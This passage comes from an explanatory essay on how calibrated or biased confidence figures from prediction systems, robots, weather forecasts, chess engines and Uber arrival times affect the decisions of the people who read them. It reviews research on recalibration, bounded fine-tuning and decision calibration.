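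Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call such rules monotone. They prove that in infinitely many cases, every monotone rule falls short of the best possible rule, even when the system's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true frequency. They propose calibrating the system's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the robot would ask what the person can hear and then show 10%, 70%, 85% or 35%, so the person could again take the rating at face value.

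They also reanalysed 15,063 answers from 471 people on Vodrahalli's four tasks. The cities task was the only one where people's confidence after receiving advice separated the two possible outcomes better than the AI's confidence did. It was also the task where the AI's confidence and people's own confidence were best aligned. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways, and the researchers called for a controlled experiment.

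*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a study with 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw the AI's confidence and could change the guess. Participants won a point, worth £0.12, for each correct guess and lost a point for each wrong one.

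Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, the sample tended to contain too few red cards when the pile had more red than the AI's figure implied, and too many when it had less. The person's impression and the AI's figure could then both point the wrong way. The researchers measured this by the largest amount by which the true frequency of red fell when neither confidence did. It was 20 points in this group and 6 and 10 points in the others. (In the example with the doors it would be 50, the drop from lit, silent doors to lit doors with voices.)

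When people's first guess was not the best one for the pile, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best one after seeing the AI's confidence. Since the AI was calibrated for everyone, calibration can't explain the difference. But the groups also saw different samples of cards, so they started with different knowledge. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing only rounds in which people's first guesses were equally good or bad.

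A fourth group saw the same misleading samples as the least aligned group, but the confidence they were shown was recalibrated to suit their own. This reduced the misalignment from 20 points to 12, but improved the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points.

A reader can also misuse a calibrated number by misunderstanding the data behind it. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor whose program accurately predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. The right treatment depends on which patients the program learned from. If they had received minimal treatment, heavy treatment might extend this patient's life, but if they had already received the heaviest treatment, more of it would probably only add suffering.

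In a simulation of a perfectly rational decision maker who learns from such predictions, one wrong prior belief could be enough to make the outcome worse than having no prediction at all. No people took part, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. A robot's route estimate could mislead in a similar way. Even if a small robot does have an 80% chance of getting through, a manager who believes the figure came from trolleys may send a trolley to a flight of steps.

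The same missing information is a problem for other ways of combining people and machines. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines programs that merge a person's answer with a model's probabilities, and programs that pass each case to either the person or the model. Existing ways of merging don't preserve the person's calibration, partly because the program receives only an answer. It gets the same input from a person who is 55% sure as from one who is 95% sure.

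A program that passes some cases to a person must identify which cases the person handles better. In the example with the doors, it could learn to give dark doors to the person, who tries those with voices, and lit doors to the robot, which tries them all. That again gives 280 right choices. Reaching 310 would require information about the voices. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the passing rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases the person handles better, and conclude that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe.

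Their review of earlier work on advice also shows that the evidence on calibration is mixed. In one study they cite, by Cao and colleagues, confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. They summarise Vodrahalli's finding as showing that people can benefit from under- or overconfident advice, but Vodrahalli's main experiments with people tested advice made to look more certain. The case for making advice look less certain comes mostly from calculations about hypothetical readers.

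### A 20% chance of rain

Weather forecasters also have reasons to adjust a number for the reader's benefit. *Wet Bias* (The Daily Omnivore, 2014), which summarises an argument in Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, says that viewers may take a low chance of rain to mean no rain and then get angry when it rains. It quotes a Dr Rose of The Weather Channel as saying that the company would be "in trouble" if its rain forecasts had no bias.

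Bickel and Kim measured how far the channel's same-day forecasts were from the actual frequency of rain.

| Same-day forecasts | Average chance stated | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| October to March | 21.0% | 18.1% |
| April to September | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Forecasts of exactly 20% | 20% | 5.5% |

The channel gave a same-day figure of 20% on 4,930 occasions. Rain should have followed about 986 of these but followed only about 270.

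These figures show that the forecasts were biased, but not whether anyone had a motive for biasing them. Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias could be a by-product of the channel's editing software. Forecasters changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Descriptions of dry weather covered every probability up to 29%, so the program seemed to treat all those probabilities as nearly the same.

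People also respond to whether a forecast is good news, which gives forecasters a different reason to bias it. Stavrova and Evans asked 144 people to imagine that they owned a clothing business and had hired two analysts, one 80% certain of a forecast and the other 76%. When the more certain analyst also predicted the larger rise in sales, people preferred that analyst, with an average rating of 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 9. When the more certain analyst predicted the smaller rise, the average was 5.3, which was not significantly different from indifference. In further experiments, people playing the analysts chose methods that gave more optimistic but less reliable forecasts, and they overestimated how much clients wanted optimism. The scenarios were all hypothetical, but the results suggest that users may not object to a robot's optimism until something goes wrong.

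Shading a forecast can help one reader and harm another. Suppose the true chance of rain is 5.5% and the forecast is 20%. A roofer should cover an open roof whenever the chance is above 2%, but treats 5.5% as no chance at all. The 20% forecast gets the roof covered. The person from the first section loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting wet without one. At the true chance of rain, this person loses an average of 0.945 × 0.1, or about 0.09, by carrying the umbrella and 0.055 × 0.9, or about 0.05, by leaving it at home. The 20% forecast leads this person to carry it, which nearly doubles the expected loss.

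So far, the evidence for this harm of reuse consists of calculations like this one and the example of the robot that passed its inflated estimate to a long cart. Bickel and Kim compared forecasts with rain gauges and did not study what viewers did. Vodrahalli's and Li's participants each used the displayed confidence for one task, so neither experiment tested the effect of using it for another.

### From city photos to corridors

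None of these studies showed people a planner's inflated route estimates. Their participants had just answered the same question themselves, and the number they saw was an estimate of how likely the advice was to be right. A manager who asks Stein's robot about a classroom may have no answer of their own to compare with the 90%, and may want the figure for something other than the robot's route.

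The errors in a planner's likelihoods could also be harder to learn than those of Li's overconfident AI, whose confidence was 10 points too high on average throughout the test. People failed to correct for that error even after a warning. When a planner's likelihoods have adapted to produce good routes, the size of the error can depend on the distances in each building. A likelihood may be 30 points too high at one door and slightly too low at the next, so a user who learned to subtract 10 points would sometimes make the figure less accurate.

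## Can a system act well and still report honest numbers?

If a planner inflates its likelihoods by different amounts for different doors, users can't correct the figures themselves, so the engineer has to. The engineer has several options, because a robot can plan with one figure and show people another.

### Moving the bias out of the probability

The simplest remedy is to keep the probability accurate and put the bias in a separate, named term, such as UCB1's exploration bonus or the value of information that Arnob and Stein subtract from the cost of failure. Adjusting a threshold also works. Suppose a robot enters a door when its likelihood is above 60%, and an engineer finds that the robot does better with more optimism. Lowering the threshold to 40% has the same effect on the robot as adding 20 points to every likelihood, but it leaves the likelihoods usable for people. The umbrella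 carrier in Gopalan and Hu's example uses a threshold of 10%, so nobody has to exaggerate the forecast.

Chess engines search through possible moves and score the positions they lead to, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The engine Stockfish had a setting called contempt that biased these scores. A developer's note, copied on the testing site Next Chess Move as *Dev Builds » 20180418-1549* (2018), describes contempt as an "optimism value" that the engine adds to one colour to keep the tension in a position instead of simplifying it.

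An earlier note, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326* (2018), reports tests against an old version that was about 130 Elo points weaker. Raising contempt from zero to 40 centipawns gained 30 Elo points, which would raise the newer engine's expected score from about 68% to about 72%. Against the current version, a contempt of 20 passed the developers' test for doing no harm and 25 failed, so they made 20 the default. A chess engine normally searches as if its opponent played equally well, so some optimism is justified against a weaker one. Similarly, in the corridor A example, an inflated likelihood offset an overstated penalty for failure.

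People also use engines to analyse positions, and then they want an unbiased score. The developers therefore added an option to apply contempt to White, Black, both or neither during analysis. Contempt favoured the side to move by default, according to Stockfish's *README.md* for version 12. A user who kept the default could see an even position scored as slightly better for White and, a move later, slightly better for Black.

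The Contempt setting worked only with Stockfish's handwritten evaluation. According to a note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (2021), the developers tried hard to make it work with the newer neural network, but "nothing really worked", and they removed it in 2021. A separate bias term may need redesigning whenever the estimates around it change, and it requires an engineer who knows what the bias is for and roughly how large it should be. If training has unintentionally inflated a likelihood, there is no separate term to switch off.

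### Correcting the figure before display

In that case, the engineer can leave the planner alone and correct the figure before anyone sees it. Gopalan and Hu define the recalibration of a predictor p as

p̂(x) = E[y | p(x) = v],

where v is the value that p gives for case x. In other words, each rating is replaced by the frequency observed among cases with that rating.

Suppose a robot gave each of 100 doors a 60% chance of leading through, and 40 of them did. The planner keeps using 60%, but the screen shows 40%. In the corridor A example, the inflated 60% shortened the robot's average trip but sent the long cart the wrong way. If the cart receives the recalibrated 40% instead, it calculates 56 metres for corridor A and takes the 50-metre route B, so both vehicles make their best choice.

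Since the new figures are calibrated, readers with no other information can take them at face value. Recalibration can even correct severe distortion. When training rewarded only agreement with the oracle, classrooms that led through between 5% and 95% of the time received likelihoods between 52% and 62%. If one network gave five recognisable kinds of classroom five ratings across that range, a good record would correct 52% to 5% and 62% to 95%. But the ratings would be only two or three points apart, so a little noise would mix up the kinds. The ratings would also shift with the distances in the building, so the engineer would have to sort the record by distance as well as by rating.

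The record needs to be large, because with 100 doors at a given rating, an observed frequency of 40% is compatible with a true frequency of about 30% to 50%. A robot in service also collects results only for the doors it enters, which may differ from the ones it passes. Engineers have to repeat the work whenever the network changes, and in Stein's experiment it changed in the middle of a trip.

Uber corrects its arrival times in a similar way. *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022) describes a routing engine that finds the best path and adds up the expected time on each road segment. The total can be wrong because drivers take other routes, make mistakes or have to look for parking. A second model predicts the difference between this total and the actual time, and the system adds the predicted difference to the total. The second model doesn't choose the route, so the time used for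 routing can differ from the time used elsewhere. In tests, the correction reduced the mean and median absolute error. According to Uber's *DeepETA*, the company put the model into production for four-wheel trips worldwide. The model makes separate adjustments for groups such as deliveries and rides, because their errors differ. A robot could likewise use separate records for classrooms and hallways.

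Uber also needs different estimates for different purposes. Suppose ten similar trips take 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 18 and 30 minutes. Hu and colleagues say that fares require an average, which here is 13 minutes. A rider with a train to catch might prefer 18 minutes, which only one trip in ten exceeded. Uber's training method lets engineers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates relative to overestimates, so they can produce a cautious estimate where arriving late is worse than arriving early. Hu and colleagues say only that the times shown to users "may call for" such estimates. Both 13 and 18 minutes are honest figures if labelled "average time" and "nine trips in ten take no longer than this" respectively.

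### The figure that drove the choice

Recalibration makes it harder for a robot to explain its choices. In the corridor A example, the robot can truthfully report before recalibration that it gave the corridor a 60% chance and would have taken route B below 50%. If the engineer corrects only the reported estimate to 40%, the explanation no longer makes sense, because at 40% the robot would have taken route B. The 40% is accurate for the corridors, but the planner used 60% to make the choice.

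The engineer can fix the sentence by converting the switching point to a frequency too. Suppose corridors rated 50% lead through 30% of the time. The robot can then report that corridors like this one lead through 40% of the time and that it would have switched below 30%. If higher ratings always go with higher frequencies, the corridors rated above 50% are the same ones that lead through more than 30% of the time, so the converted explanation is accurate about both the building and when the robot would switch.

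But it doesn't reproduce the planner's calculation. Someone who puts 40% into the planner's equation gets 56 metres for corridor A and will conclude that the robot should have taken route B. An engineer looking for the fault needs to know that the planner used 0.6, because the gap between 0.6 and 0.4 suggests that another figure, such as the penalty for failure, is wrong too. The conversion is also harder for Stein's explanations, which change four estimates at once and include distances as well as likelihoods.

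Lc0, a chess engine that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, lets users choose which score they see. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists a setting that reports the values used in the search when set to 0 and "attempts an objective eval" when set to 1, the default. Lc0 (2023) recommends 1 for preparing openings against a weaker opponent, so that contempt influences the choice of moves but not the reported score. Suppose line A has an objective score of 0 and line B has +0.1, but with contempt they score +0.5 and +0.3. The engine then recommends A while displaying a lower score for it than for B, and a user who doesn't know about contempt may suspect a bug.

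Lc0 recommends the setting 0 for following a game between two particular players, because the adjusted chances are then more realistic for players with those ratings. An adjustment that biases an objective score can therefore produce a better estimate of something else. "Chance of winning for a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one" is a good label if the figure fits it. In an early version the figure didn't fit, and according to Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), users had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate players rated 2700 and 2300. For a video series, grandmaster Sadler had entered 2700 and 2300 at half strength, which was roughly equivalent to 2300 against 1950 at full strength under the corrected model.

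A robot could simply report both figures, as long as only one of them is called a chance.

| Figure | Possible label | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Planning weight; the robot takes route B below 0.5 | Checking or predicting the robot's choice |
| 40% | Of 100 corridors with this weight, 40 led to the goal | Planning another trip |

The second label should also list the buildings and the robot that the record comes from, so that a manager doesn't apply it to a trolley that can't climb steps. It is unclear whether people would use the two figures correctly. In the experiments described in the last section, people saw one confidence figure at a time, and a warning about that figure made them reject more good advice. A second figure that differs from the first might have the same effect.

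### Limiting the drift during training

Reporting both figures does not limit how far apart they can be. Damani and colleagues brought a language model's stated number closer to the truth by adding a Brier score to the model's reward. Yang and colleagues instead limit how far training for decisions can move a prediction from its starting point.

Their method, decision-focused fine-tuning, begins with a model trained for accuracy. A small neural network then multiplies each prediction by

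(1 − ε) + 2ε × σ(h),

where h is the network's output for that case, σ is the logistic function, which lies between 0 and 1, and ε is the chosen limit. With ε = 0.1, no prediction can move by more than 10%. Only the small network is trained to lower the decision loss, so the method also works with models that gradient descent can't adjust, such as decision trees and simulations.

In the earlier example of a straight line through a curve, the model predicted 21 minutes for route B at traffic level 3, and the driver wrongly took the 20-minute route A. A 5% limit allows the prediction to fall to 19.95, just enough to correct the choice. The predictions at other traffic levels don't have to change, because the multiplier can be different for each. But a tight limit can also prevent a wrong choice from being corrected. If the original model predicts 30 and 40 minutes for two routes, their order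 can't change unless the limit ε is above 1/7, or about 14%.

Yang and colleagues prove that the root mean squared error can rise by at most ε times the root mean square of the original predictions. For predictions of 30 and 40 minutes and a limit ε of 10%, the error can rise by at most about 3.5 minutes. They tested the method on a problem from the ride-hailing company DiDi Chuxing, which had to divide a subsidy budget among 105 cities. The decision loss below is a percentage of the best possible result.

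| Model | Decision loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained for accuracy | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| The decision trees, fine-tuned within a limit | 2.39% | 0.49 |
| DiDi's simulation | 2.79% | 0.0259 |
| The simulation, fine-tuned within a limit | 2.11% | 0.0261 |

Fine-tuning matched the decisions of the network trained with SPO+ while adding only a little prediction error. With the simulation, it removed about a quarter of the decision loss. Raising ε above 0.2 improved decisions only slightly more, while the prediction error kept growing.

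The gains were much smaller on four artificial problems. Fine-tuning lowered the decision loss from 4.49% to 4.39% on one and from 15.92% to 15.91% on another. On one of the four, a neural network trained only for accuracy had a lower decision loss than the fine-tuned model, 14.46% against 15.97%. Yang and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model couldn't move far enough from its weaker starting point.

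The limit also restricts only the distance from the original model, so it guarantees little if that model was wrong. A limit that suits costs may be far too loose for probabilities. For example, the artificial problems used ε = 0.5, which would let a robot's likelihood rise from an accurate 0.6 to 0.9.

### Promising less than full calibration

An engineer who knows who the readers are, or how much they have at stake, may not need full calibration.

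Gopalan and Hu describe measuring a particular reader's loss as the average payoff from the best possible rule for using the predictions, minus the average payoff from trusting them. Suppose a predictor gives every corridor a 60% chance of leading through, but only 40% do. Someone who acts whenever the chance is above 10% loses nothing, because they would act at either figure. The long cart loses 6 metres. If an engineer knows that a number will have only one use, a small loss for that use is enough.

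Calibration decision loss is the largest such loss over every possible decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. For this predictor it is about 0.33. The reader who loses this much gets slightly more than 0.67 for entering a corridor that leads through, 1 for staying out of one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. At the predicted 60%, entering looks slightly better, with an expected payoff just above 0.4 compared with 0.4 for staying out. Entering actually averages about 0.27, while staying out would average 0.6.

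The calibration decision loss always lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error. With an error of 5 percentage points, the loss can be as high as 0.10 if the predictor rates every case at 50% and the true frequency is 55%. If ratings are instead spread evenly over almost the whole scale and each is 5 points too high, the loss is about 0.0025, because only the few ratings near a decision's threshold affect that decision. Likelihoods are therefore especially risky to reuse when training has pushed many of them close to a point where the decision changes.

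A small calibration decision loss is enough for readers the engineer has never met, as long as their stakes are limited. If a reader's best and worst payoffs differ by £10,000, a loss of 0.01 could cost them £100 per decision on average.

Decision calibration means that a known group of readers can rely on predictions to estimate their average losses. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a list of loss functions and a list of decision rules. For every combination of the two, the average loss calculated from the predictions must equal the average loss that actually follows. The invented record below shows how this can hold for one reader but not another.

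| Rating | Doors | Led through |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 30 |
| 40% | 100 | 30 |
| 60% | 100 | 70 |
| 80% | 100 | 70 |

Every rating is wrong by 10 points. But for a manager who sends a trolley only through doors rated above 50%, the ratings predict that 70% of the doors used and 30% of the doors rejected lead through. Both predictions are correct, so the promise holds for this manager. A second manager, who requires a rating of at least 75%, will use the doors rated 80% and find that only 70% of them lead through.

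Errors can also cancel in a way that harms the first manager. If 45 of the doors rated 60% led through and 95 of those rated 80% did, the average for the chosen doors would still be 70%, but the doors rated 60% would no longer be worth trying. The engineer can rule this out by adding the second manager's rule to the list, because that rule separates the two groups.

For a single yes-or-no question, an engineer may as well aim for full calibration. Decision calibration is more useful when a prediction has many parts. Twenty doors with ten possible ratings each give 10²⁰ combinations, too many for any record to cover. Tang and colleagues prove that a program can make any predictor approximately decision-calibrated without increasing its squared error, and that the number of cases it needs doesn't depend on how many quantities are needed to describe the readers' losses. Their proof assumes readers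 who usually, but not always, pick the option that looks better. Such a reader might choose an option with a predicted loss of 0.3 over one with 0.4 about 73% of the time. For readers who always pick the option that looks best, they prove that even checking whether a predictor is decision-calibrated takes more cases as the number of quantities grows.

### Rankings and words

Stein's suggestion of leaving out exact figures would avoid some of this work. A robot could say that it would have taken the hallway if the classroom had been less likely to lead through. That statement is true whether the robot's estimate was 60% or 90%, and it implies neither figure, so it removes the false reading. But it also leaves out how close the decision was and whether the classroom is worth trying for anyone else.

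Rankings are also safer to report than figures if the inflation keeps the estimates in order. Doubling the likelihoods of the kitchen counter and the dresser left the counter first. But inflation that varies from door to door can change the order, and even the top-ranked door may not offer the 80% chance a manager needs. A ranking also needs a label that states what it ranks by. In the earlier search example, the robot did best to try a shelf 4 metres away before a desk 10 metres away, although the object was four times as likely to be on the desk. An owner who mistook this search order for a ranking by likelihood might look on the shelf.

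A robot that reports words such as "likely" instead of numbers can still mislead people. If it calls 100 doors "likely" to lead through and 40 of them do, the word misleads people much as a figure of 60% would, but the error is harder to prove because readers disagree about what "likely" means. To choose accurate words, an engineer needs the same record of outcomes as for recalibration, and with that record the robot could show 40% instead.
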